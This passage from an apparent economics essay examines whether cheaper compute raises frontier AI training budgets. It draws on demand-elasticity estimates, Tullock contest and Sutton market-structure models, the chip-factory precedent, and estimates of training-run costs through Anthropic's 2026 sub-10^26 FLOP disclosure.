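The essay more usefully distinguishes between kinds of efficiency. Several of the techniques in DeepSeek's V3 model should still help in the largest training runs, so they make such runs more attractive. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly makes it cheaper to match what someone else has already achieved. It doesn't lower p in the formulas above for a lab that wants to go beyond the frontier, so it gives that lab no reason to plan a bigger run.

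Computing's share of the economy has since recovered. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment* (2026), US business investment in computers and related equipment rose from an annual rate of $186 billion at the end of 2024 to $326 billion at the end of 2025. That is an increase from about 0.6% of GDP to about 1%, the same share as in 2000. A later estimate by Epoch AI, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, also counts data center construction and networking equipment. As the 2025 essay had predicted, saturation in the older uses of computers stopped mattering once a new use appeared.

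But this time the official price of computers was rising. In the first quarter of 2026, spending on computers was 73.3% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and 65.4% higher after adjusting for inflation (*Real gross private domestic investment*, 2026), which implies that prices had risen by about 5%. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices were rising at an annual rate of 13.1% by the third quarter, and blames demand for chips. Investment in computers still grew at a rate of 37.4% that quarter, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*.

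When price and quantity rise together, the most likely cause is that buyers want more at any given price. But the official index covers all computers and may miss some of the improvement between generations of AI chips. By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar bought far more AI computing at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, so the rise in spending during 2025 could be partly a response to better chips. That explanation is less plausible for spring and summer 2026, when chip rental prices were also rising.

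### How customers respond to cheaper AI

Economists have started to measure the elasticity of demand for AI services directly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Their main difficulty was that better models cost more and attract more use, which can make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. When they ignored differences between models, they estimated an elasticity of only 0.55.

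To get round this, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so several companies sell the same model at different prices. If one company cuts its price for a model and its sales rise relative to other companies selling the same model that day, quality can't be the reason. This comparison gave an elasticity of 1.11. Taken at face value, that figure implies that halving the price would raise the number of tokens sold 2.2-fold and total spending by 8%.

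The estimate's margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so it doesn't establish that spending would rise at all. It is also probably too high for the market as a whole, because a company that cuts its price takes customers from others selling the same model, which adds nothing to total demand. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule out one over several years, because firms need time to find uses for AI and build it into their work. whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, also used OpenRouter data and found an elasticity of almost exactly one.

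OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a much larger price change, a promotion from July 27 to August 14, 2026, that made OpenAI's Terra model up to 60% cheaper and its Luna model up to 90% cheaper. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. At the full discounts, customers would have spent about 2.2 times as much on Terra as before and 1.4 times as much on Luna, which implies elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1.

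Most of this was not new demand for AI. The two models' share of all tokens on the platform rose by 7.1 percentage points, while competitors' share fell by 5.3 points. The models were less than three weeks old when the promotion began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. In the six days after the promotion ended, when the price of both models doubled, their daily use was 38% higher than during the promotion. Six days is a short time, but customers responding mainly to price would not have increased their use when it doubled.

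*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher elasticity, 1.42, and presents it as confirmation of the Jevons paradox. The figure comes from a simulated market in which the price of AI suddenly halves. It is weak evidence about real customers because it follows from how the simulated ones behave.

These studies measure how many tokens customers buy from existing models, so even a perfect estimate would only partly show how cheaper compute affects training spending. A lab pays for training before it sells the first token, and the cost doesn't depend on how many it sells later. Token sales affect training budgets by changing the lab's revenue. If the elasticity is close to one, cheaper tokens bring in about as much revenue as before, and a lab that spends a fixed share of its revenue on training has no more to spend. Over several years the elasticity could be higher,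 and cheaper compute would then raise training budgets by increasing revenue.

A lab planning a bigger run most needs to know how much more customers will pay for a better model. The evidence on this is somewhat more favourable to Amodei. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Customers used the lower prices to move to better models, much as Amodei says labs use their savings to train better ones. On a 100-point index of capability, the score of the model behind the median token rose from 30 in January 2025 to 44 at the end of the year.

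Better models were also more expensive, by about 3.9% per point on the index. Because the percentage is constant, each point adds more dollars to the price than the last, as the power formula requires. But sellers may charge more for better models partly because they cost more to run, in which case the premium overstates what a lab gains from training one.

Most customers did not want the best model available, either. At the end of 2025 the strongest models scored above 70, while 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 60 or less. Programmers chose the most capable models on average and translators some of the least capable, so demand for intelligence in translation may already be nearly saturated. Frontier models account for a larger share of revenue than of use because their tokens cost more, and the OpenRouter data exclude subscriptions to services such as ChatGPT. Still, the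 case for ever larger training runs seems to rest on a fairly small group of demanding uses, most clearly programming.

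## How rivalry shapes spending and the room for entrants

The formulas for a single lab leave out its rivals. Customers compare models, so a lab's gain from more compute depends on how much its competitors buy. Economists treat this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which everyone pays for a better chance of winning a prize and the losers don't get their money back.

Gordon Tullock proposed the best-known model of a contest in 1980 to study how much companies spend seeking monopoly profits. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) lists patent races and cities' bids for the Olympic Games among the model's later applications. Bitcoin mining fits the model almost exactly, because a miner's chance of earning the next reward equals its share of all the computing power in use. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), which applies the model to cryptocurrency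 miners, cites an estimate that their competition for computing power makes one transaction use about 80,000 times as much energy as a credit card payment.

### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose n labs compete for a prize V, which here is a fixed sum, such as a year's profit from having the best model. Lab i buys c_i units of compute at price p, and all the labs together buy C. If the lab's chance of winning equals its share of the compute, its expected profit is

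V × c_i/C − p × c_i

One more unit of compute raises the lab's chance of winning by (C − c_i)/C². The lab keeps buying until that increase is worth only what the unit costs:

V × (C − c_i)/C² = p

Identical labs each buy C/n. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives their total spending:

pC = V × (n − 1)/n

Total spending doesn't depend on the price of compute. Two labs competing for $10 billion spend $5 billion in total, and three spend $6.7 billion. If the price halves, each lab buys twice as much compute, so its chance of winning stays the same and it saves nothing. The price elasticity of demand for compute is exactly one, as in the logarithmic case for a single lab, but here it results from rivalry.

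A lab that tried to keep the saving from cheaper chips would end up worse off if its rival bought more compute. In the two-lab contest, each lab spends $2.5 billion. When the price of compute halves, both could buy as much as before, save $1.25 billion each and still have an even chance of winning. But either lab could then do better by buying 83% more compute, which would raise its chance of winning to 65%. Its rival would still save $1.25 billion on compute but lose almost $1.5 billion in expected winnings. So both labs buy more compute until each is spending $2.5 billion again.

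In this model, total spending rises only if the prize grows or more labs compete, and going from two labs to an unlimited number only doubles it. Each lab's spending falls as rivals enter, from $2.5 billion with two labs to $1.9 billion with four, so new rivals can't explain why the cost of a frontier run has grown 3.5-fold a year. The prize, or what labs and their investors believe it to be, must have grown about as fast. That is plausible, given that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year. Cheaper compute may also have raised spending, but only by enlarging the prize, since it could make models with more valuable uses possible.

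Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs. In Gan's main example, two labs put 11% of their compute into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. However, Gan's labs hold back because of the danger of a catastrophe that would ruin them all, and each lab takes less of that danger into account as the number of labs grows. When Gan holds the danger from each lab's work constant, adding a fourth or fifth lab need not increase the others' research. Tullock's contest fits better if labs worry more about the compute bill than about the risk of catastrophe.

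The assumption that a lab's chance of winning equals its share of compute may also be wrong. In Tullock's formula, the chance of winning depends only on the ratios between contestants' efforts. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that results can differ significantly if success depends on the differences instead. Cheaper compute would then widen the compute lead that an extra $100 million buys, which would give labs a reason to spend more.

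But the ratio version probably fits AI better. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in Amodei's illustration, a lab with twice its rival's compute has the same lead in capability whether both training runs are large or small. Customers may still favour the better model more strongly than Tullock's formula implies. Raising each lab's compute to a power r before calculating the shares allows for this. Total spending is then r × V × (n − 1)/n, as long as r is small enough for the labs to break even. The price of compute still has no effect on total spending.

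### Who can afford to compete

Labs pay different prices for compute. If lab i pays p_i, the same reasoning gives its share of the compute, and so its chance of winning:

share of lab i = 1 − p_i × C/V

If this comes out at zero or below, the lab buys nothing. The shares of the n active labs add up to one, so C/V equals (n − 1) divided by the sum of their prices. A lab therefore competes only if

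p_i < (sum of the active labs' prices) ÷ (n − 1)

If two incumbents each pay 1 per unit, their prices add up to 2 and n − 1 is 1, so an entrant has to pay less than 2. Counting the entrant as a third active lab gives the same limit. The table shows an entrant whose price starts at 2.50 per unit, in a contest for $10 billion.

| Change in price | Incumbents pay | Entrant pays | Entrant must pay less than | Entrant's chance of winning | Total spending |
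|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | Stays out | $5.0 billion |
| Everyone's price halves | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Stays out | $5.0 billion |
| Only the entrant's price halves | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 23% | $6.5 billion |

Halving everyone's price doesn't help the entrant, because the limit halves too. A price cut for the entrant alone lets it in, and total spending rises because a third lab is now competing. If only the incumbents get a cut, an entrant can be driven out. For example, if the entrant in the bottom row kept paying 1.25 while the incumbents negotiated their price down to 0.50, the limit would fall to 1 and the entrant would have to drop out.

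The limit also falls as the number of incumbents grows. It is 1.50 against three labs that pay 1 and 1.33 against four. An outside lab that rents Google's TPUs pays at least a quarter more than Google does. If it paid only a quarter more, it could compete against four labs that pay Google's cost, but not against five.

Better algorithms reduce training costs, as lower chip prices do. When the methods are published, everyone's costs fall and the limit stays the same in relative terms, but secret methods favour whoever has them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, 2023) expect the biggest spenders to have more secret methods because they employ more talented researchers.

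A price just under the limit still leaves an entrant little profit. In this contest, a lab's expected profit is its share squared times the prize. The entrant in the bottom row can expect about $530 million, but only $204 million at a price of 1.50. It has to pay for researchers, data and any failed first attempts out of that profit.

Such costs also limit the number of equal labs. Each of n labs expects V/n², which for a $10 billion prize is $1.1 billion with three labs and $625 million with four. If assembling a research team costs $700 million, only three labs will compete, however cheap compute gets. Quadrupling the prize allows seven. The number of labs therefore grows only with the square root of the prize.

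### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that in some industries the number of big firms stops growing. His theory concerns sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Sutton calls these costs exogenous in industries where technology largely determines them. A bakery, for example, needs an oven, and the oven costs the same in a large town as in a small one, so a larger town has room for more bakeries.

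In other industries, firms choose how much to spend on making their product more attractive, usually through advertising or research. Sutton calls these costs endogenous. In a larger market, each firm has more to gain from outspending its rivals, so spending grows with the market and uses up the money that would have supported more firms.

*Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) sets out the theorem behind this claim. If a firm that spends K times as much on fixed costs as any rival always earns at least a fraction d of the market's size, before deducting those costs, then the largest firm's market share can't fall below a certain minimum, however large the market becomes.

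Suppose, for example, that K is 3 and d is 30% in a market with $10 billion of sales. If the biggest spender spent only $500 million on its product, a newcomer could spend $1.5 billion and earn $3 billion. To rule out such entry, the biggest spender must already be spending at least $1 billion. It needs at least $1 billion of sales to cover that cost, which is 10% of the market. In a $100 billion market, the minimum spending rises to $10 billion, which again requires 10% of sales. Because the fixed cost grows tenfold along with the market, there is still no room for many small firms all selling the best product.

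Ellickson tested the theory on American food shops. Supermarkets compete by building larger stores with a wider selection, which is a fixed cost, while small grocery stores compete mostly on location. The four largest supermarket firms' combined share stayed above 30% even in the largest cities, and this figure was stable between 1972 and 1998. Among small grocers, the lowest combined share of the four largest firms was below 10%.

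### How well frontier AI fits the theory

The theory applies only if firms improve quality mainly through fixed spending and better quality wins a large share of the market. Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, because a lab trains a model once and can then sell it to any number of customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded from these economies of scale that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. But labs can also improve answers by letting a model generate more text before it replies, which adds to the cost of every question. The theory applies less well to labs that rely more on this method to improve quality.

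It is harder to tell how much market share a better model wins. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a revised version of the 2023 paper, describes a market that had changed completely in 14 months. Sixteen labs had overtaken the original GPT-4. In a ranking based on users' comparisons of two models' answers, OpenAI's leading model beat Google's second-placed model only 55% of the time and Anthropic's fourth-placed model 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

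This is compatible with Sutton's theory, although it looks like a refutation of the natural monopoly prediction. The theory sets a minimum for concentration and allows several large firms of similar quality. Tough price competition between near-identical models also makes a real lead more valuable, since the leader can raise its price. The sixteen labs had passed a model that was 20 months old, which is weak evidence of how many could match the best one at the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter, and Sutton would expect an entrant to get in by spending as much as the leaders.

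A better test is whether the number of frontier labs has grown with the market. In November 2024 the four top-ranked labs were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, and according to Gan they were the same four plus Meta and Nvidia. Revenue had grown enormously by then. The check is rough because the accord left out Chinese labs and its signatory list was not a ranking, but it is consistent with growth going into bigger budgets instead of more competitors.

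The theory fits less well where customers want different things. If programmers, translators and hospitals each prefer a different kind of model, a lab that triples its spending on a general model may win only the programmers. The fraction d is then small, and so is the minimum share. Customers' choices on OpenRouter showed that their preferences do differ. Korinek and Vipra count more than a hundred notable language models released since early 2023, some of them small enough to run on a laptop or a phone.

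Pilz and colleagues explain which uses are likely to behave like this. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody can win customers by spending more on them. In trading or law, by contrast, rivals use models against each other, and a small advantage can bring a disproportionate reward.

A specialised developer is therefore fairly safe from the spending race if its task gains little from a more capable model, or if it has data that the big labs lack. It is less safe when a general model improves at every task. A lab that spends money to win programmers as customers may also make its model better at legal work, and a company that sells only a legal model then has to match that improvement with much less revenue. Sutton's theory seems to describe the market for the most capable general models, with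 a more fragmented market beneath it. Vipra and Korinek likewise expected intense competition behind the frontier.

### The precedent of chip factories

Chip manufacturing is an older industry in which the product got cheaper while the cost of competing rose. Pilz and colleagues cite data showing that consumer prices for Intel's processors fell by 42% a year from 2004 to 2013, while their performance improved by 29% a year. Yet factories kept getting more expensive, a pattern that a white paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls Rock's Law, under which the cost of making chips rises exponentially as they get denser. The paper puts the cost of an advanced factory at $10 billion to $20 billion. One of the newest machines for printing circuits onto silicon costs more than $400 million.

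Estimates for factories that make the latest generation of chips, known as 2nm, are higher. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports the consultancy IBS's estimate of $28 billion, about $8 billion more than a factory for the previous generation. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, thinks a new leading-edge factory could cost $55 billion or more. These estimates are probably for factories of different sizes, but even $28 billion is not far below the $38 billion up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center.

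Far fewer companies make leading-edge chips than a generation ago. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* lists only two that make them at scale for other firms, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. Intel, which mainly makes its own designs, is the third company at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*, Intel and Samsung both had 2nm chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, and TSMC's are due in the third. TechInsights expects contract chipmaking sales to grow 29% in 2026, to $253 billion. As Sutton's theory predicts, a larger market has come with more expensive factories and very few firms.

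Tesla and SpaceX plan to enter chip manufacturing with a huge factory in Texas called the Terafab, and Lapedus reports that Intel is joining them. Like xAI, the project depends on Musk's ability to raise an enormous sum, but it also needs an existing manufacturer's help.

The history of chips is weaker support for the idea that falling unit costs cause the escalation. Manufacturers traditionally made chips denser because doing so made each transistor cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that this reason had already weakened when demand from AI gave them a new one. Factories kept getting more expensive anyway. In terms of the contest, the new demand made the prize larger. If labs' training budgets follow the same pattern, they could keep rising even if computing stopped getting cheaper.

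The comparison fails in several ways, most of which favour entrants to AI. A company can't make 2nm chips with anything cheaper than a 2nm factory, but an AI lab can start with a small training run on rented chips, so it risks less money before it has a product. Knowledge also leaks more easily from an AI lab. A rival can learn from a model's answers or download an open-weight model, but examining a finished chip doesn't give it the means to make one.

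A chip factory can produce only a limited number of wafers a month, so customers that the best manufacturer can't serve have to go elsewhere. A lab with the best model, by contrast, can serve more customers by adding computers, without training the model again. Plentiful chips therefore make it easier for one lab to take most of the market.

### When rivals copy quickly

Easy copying reduces the prize for having the best model, which weakens the argument that rivalry keeps pushing costs up. Suppose the best model earns its owner an extra $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and the next generation of models arrives after ten months. If nobody catches up before then, the prize is $10 billion and two equal labs spend $5 billion competing for it. If others can copy the model after four months, the prize shrinks to $4 billion and spending drops to $2 billion. Halving the price of compute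 instead would have left spending at $5 billion. How long the leaders' advantage lasts therefore matters for their budgets as well as for their followers.

In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one third if all three are level. The same formula gives about 39% for a three-month lead. These percentages are illustrations, because Gan set how strongly a lead affects the odds to reproduce an assumed pace of research. But a shorter lead would reduce the leader's chances in any version of the model in which a longer lead improves them.

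Gan also considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its findings at once, so none can get ahead. The share of compute devoted to research then falls from 50% to 0.06%. A drop this large is unlikely in reality, because the labs in Gan's model do research only to reach advanced AI earlier and share the risk of a catastrophe, whereas actual labs also want to sell better models soon. Gan adds that real releases come with a delay and that labs keep some of their research private.

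Labs can respond to faster copying by releasing models more often. In the example, copying means that nobody earns the extra $1 billion for six months out of every ten. If the leaders could produce a new generation every four months, somebody would always be earning it, and annual spending would return to its old level, although each generation's budget would still be 60% smaller. Korinek and Vipra saw something like this in 2024. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times in less than 20 months, several times just after a rival had taken first place. But updates are cheaper than new generations, and a lab can't speed up a large training run indefinitely.

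A leader also keeps part of the prize after rivals copy its model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had 69% of the market for generative AI. A year later, OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, even though several rivals had models about as good. Pilz and colleagues list network effects and economies of scale among the advantages that a leader can keep after losing its technical lead. If a lead of a few months brings in customers who stay for years, copying takes away much less of the prize than the example suggests.

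Copying may even increase spending by keeping rivals closely matched. AI World's *The real cost of AI* (2026) applies a 2005 study by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues to the competition between the United States and China. That study used data on British companies and found that innovation peaked when competitors were closely matched. When one firm is far ahead, the others give up and the leader can relax.

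Tullock's contest has the same property. Cornes and Hartley prove that m active contestants spend at most (m − 1)/m of the prize in total, and reach that limit only if they are identical. Suppose one of two labs has to pay three times as much as the other for the same useful compute. Together they spend $3.75 billion on a $10 billion prize. If the weaker lab becomes the leader's equal by copying its methods, they spend $5 billion. But if copying also shrinks the prize by more than a quarter, total spending falls below $3.75 billion, even though the labs are more evenly matched.

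The prize in these examples is the difference between what a lab earns if it wins and what it earns if it loses. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta's first Llama model was clearly behind the frontier in 2023, and that giving it away was the company's only way to matter in the market. When followers offer older capabilities for almost nothing, a lab that fails to match the current generation of models has little to sell. Copying lowers that lab's profits, but the lab may still have just as much reason to train the next model.

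## What frontier runs have cost while compute got cheaper

If labs compete for a prize as in Tullock's contest, their training budgets depend on the size of the prize and hardly at all on the price of compute. Amodei argues in one passage that efficiency gains make labs spend more, in which case budgets should grow fastest when compute prices fall fastest. Labs rarely publish what a run cost, so checking either prediction means relying mostly on outsiders' estimates.

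### The record up to 2023

Cottier and colleagues made the first thorough estimate of how fast the cost of frontier runs was growing. They chose 41 models announced between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

They estimated the cost of the final training runs in two ways, using amortised cost, which they prefer, and rental prices. A more complete method also includes experiments, failed attempts and research staff pay, but it takes so much work that they applied it to only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

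The cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 by the preferred method, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, which means it doubled every nine months. Rental prices give 2.5-fold a year, so the choice between the two methods hardly affects the growth rate. The choice of models affects it more. Excluding models trained on Google's TPUs raises growth to about threefold a year. Google did not sell TPUs at the time, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost.

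The costs of individual models also differ widely from the trend, which accounts for only 58% of the variation in cost on a logarithmic scale. Google announced Gemini Ultra nine months after GPT-4 came out, yet Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $30 million to train, compared with $40 million for GPT-4. Google pays less for its own chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's, which probably explains much of the difference.

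Accelerators made up 44% of the cost of the average final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, networking between servers 17% and electricity 9%. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total development cost, staff 29% to 49% and energy 2% to 6%. Halving the price of all the hardware would therefore have cut the cost of developing these models by only about a quarter to a third.

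Staff costs rose almost in step with hardware costs. GPT-3 had 25 listed contributors and GPT-4 had 284, while the hardware cost of developing each model rose from $4 million to $90 million. AI researchers were not getting cheaper in those years, so a falling price can't directly explain why OpenAI paid for so many more of them. Higher expected returns would explain both increases, but cheaper computing might also explain them if it made each researcher's work more valuable.

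If the 2.4-fold trend continues from GPT-4, a training run will cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, and Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations could pay for one. Amodei expected such runs sooner, saying in an April 2024 interview that the paper cites that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within two years.

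Cottier and colleagues chose frontier models by how much compute they used, not by how capable they were. A lab that built one of the world's best models with a modest run would not have appeared in their sample. The record therefore shows that the largest runs got more expensive, but not whether the most capable models did.

### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show faster growth than Cottier and colleagues' do, with training compute rising fivefold a year since 2020 and cost rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch's figures start later and leave out other kinds of models, which may explain some of the difference.

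If training compute grows 5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, as it has since 2023, training costs should grow about 3.4-fold a year. The older price-performance rate that Cottier and colleagues used, about 1.38-fold a year, gives cost growth of 3.6-fold. The reported cost growth of 3.5-fold lies between the two.

Cheaper chips supplied only a small part of the extra compute. At these rates, a lab that kept its training budget constant for six years would have ended up with 7 to 11 times as much compute, while the largest runs grew roughly 10,000-fold, according to Epoch AI. Measured in doublings, price-performance accounts for a fifth to a quarter of that growth, and higher spending accounts for nearly all the rest. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training time grew about 1.2-fold a year, so some of the extra money went on running chips for longer.

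Estimates for individual models give a similar picture.

| Model | Released | Final training run | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020 | About $2 million | Calculated from the $4 million hardware bill for its whole development |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | $30 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | "A few tens of millions" | Anthropic's note to Ethan Mollick |
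| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $490 million | Epoch AI |

The GPT-3 figure is rough. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, so GPT-3's final run could have cost between $1 million and a little over $3 million.

Training cost rose about twentyfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in less than three years, and twelvefold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, in 28 months. Both are roughly threefold a year, so the cost of the most expensive known runs grew at a fairly steady rate for five years. Grok 4 cost more than the roughly $310 million that the 2.4-fold annual trend predicts for its date.

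Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls well below this trend. It came out five months before Grok 4 and cost perhaps a tenth as much, even though Anthropic was one of the leading labs. At the time, it could have seemed like an exception, or like a mid-sized model whose larger version would cost more.

### Did the falling price cause the rise?

Chip sales offer a rough test of whether falling prices made companies spend more. If they did, spending should have risen sharply after mid-2024, when price-performance began to improve quickly.

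Instead, on the figures from Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew fastest in 2023. The contrast is even sharper in dollars, because the later buyers got more computing for their money:

growth in spending = growth in computing power sold ÷ growth in price-performance

The last column of the table uses an assumed price elasticity of demand of 2, as in the power formula with b = 0.5. Spending then rises in proportion to price-performance, so dividing by price-performance once more shows how fast spending would have grown at constant prices.

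| Period | Computing power sold | Price-performance | Implied spending | Spending at constant prices, if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6-fold | 1.06-fold | 5.7-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 2024 and 2025, per year | 2.5-fold | About 1.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |

An elasticity of 2 would mean that, apart from the effect of lower prices, demand for AI chips grew by only about 11% a year in 2024 and 2025. That is hard to believe when Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold a year. With an elasticity of 1, lower prices had no effect on spending and underlying demand grew by about 70% a year, which is more plausible. The dollar figures are approximate, partly because the measures of computing power and price-performance may weight the chips slightly differently, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the order of the two periods.

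The timing could still mislead. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a shock that could easily have hidden a moderate effect of price. Growth also tends to slow once sales are no longer small, whatever happens to prices. The test is therefore better evidence that something other than cheaper chips can drive a boom than that cheaper chips contribute nothing.

Limited supply also complicates the test, because sales can't exceed what the factories produce. If chips were scarce in 2023, buyers wanted even more than a sixfold increase, which strengthens the case for a demand shock. If scarcity held sales down after 2024, the test could miss a response to lower prices. H100 rents fell from the middle of 2024 until October 2025, which suggests that older chips, at least, were not scarce for most of that period, though the newest ones may have been. There was a shortage in 2026,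 so that year's sales are weak evidence of how much buyers would have wanted at a lower price.

Investors may have mattered as much as customers. After ChatGPT, a lab could raise sums that nobody would have given it a year earlier. If a lab spends whatever it can raise, its demand for chips has a price elasticity of exactly one, because a lower price gets it more chips for the same money. But investors may also give more when a dollar of compute achieves more, and we can't separate these two effects using chip sales.

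Spending may also respond late to cheaper compute. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so a company that decided in late 2024 to build a larger site because of Blackwell's price-performance would be filling it with chips in late 2026. The growth rate has not picked up so far, but it is early to rule out a delayed response. Buyers can also act before an expected price fall, by reserving land and power or by putting off purchases until the better chips arrive.

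The test's largest weakness is that it covers all AI chips, most of which don't train frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, much of it for serving customers and running experiments. Even a large rise or fall in budgets for final training runs would therefore barely change the total.

The size of the largest data center is a somewhat closer measure of training scale, because a very large run needs many chips in one place. The record size has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, since xAI opened its first Colossus site in August 2024. The largest sites have grown faster than total chip sales in the same period that price-performance improved most. Cheaper chips may have encouraged larger runs, but a race among a few rich companies could also explain the pattern. Companies also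 use big sites to serve customers as well as to train models.

The cost of individual runs grew about threefold a year up to GPT-4 and at about the same rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4, although price-performance was flat for most of the second period. Two intervals between three models are too few to settle much. Still, nothing in the record requires cheaper chips to explain rising budgets, and chip sales grew fastest when chips weren't getting cheaper.

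### Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP

A more serious challenge to the record is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models, including models that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic wrote that "in many cases they used considerably less" and later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

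At the earlier example's $2 per chip-hour, such a run costs $140 million to $370 million, depending on utilisation. That is less than the estimate for Grok 4 the year before, and far less than the trends predict. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours are about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from there, they would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, at a cost of nearly $3 billion. Amodei's 2024 forecast of runs costing up to $10 billion is even further above what runs have cost, at least for most of his own company's models.

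Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, summarises his argument that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, so total training compute has become a poor guide to how capable a model is. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and without slowing its research. But he considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

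The scores Kaplan published show that a lab can improve its models without a bigger pretraining run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5 in eight months. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, yet scored only 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning made most of the difference in these cases, but it also uses compute, so the better models weren't necessarily cheaper to train.

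For Anthropic's models, algorithms plausibly contributed more than compute. Judging by its cost, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model at the 10^26 limit used five times as much. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, as Epoch AI's 2025 essay estimates, they contributed a similar factor over the roughly eighteen months between them. For models that used "considerably less" compute, algorithms contributed more. But if the compute used in the industry's largest runs really grew fivefold a year, compute contributed more than algorithms to those runs.

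Anthropic knows how much compute it used, so its statement is much better evidence than any outside estimate. But the statement is vague. The company did not say which models were above the limit, and a lab that releases small and medium models alongside its largest one can easily have "most" of its models below it. The latest Claude generation, for example, includes the smaller Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The disclosure is still a challenge because Anthropic added that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier.

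### Why outside estimates were too high

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had published one of the estimates that turned out too high. Nesov's revision, in a reply to backslashN, shows how such estimates go wrong. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so Nesov infers it from the price of their tokens. A larger model costs more to run, and an assumption about the company's profit margin and about how efficiently its chips work turns the price into a number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Training compute then follows from a standard approximation:

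training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Outsiders also have to guess the number of training tokens, usually as a multiple of the number of parameters. Halving the estimated size of a model therefore also halves the estimated number of tokens, which cuts the estimated training compute to a quarter. The table shows Nesov's guesses for the Opus 4 series before and after the disclosure.

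| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
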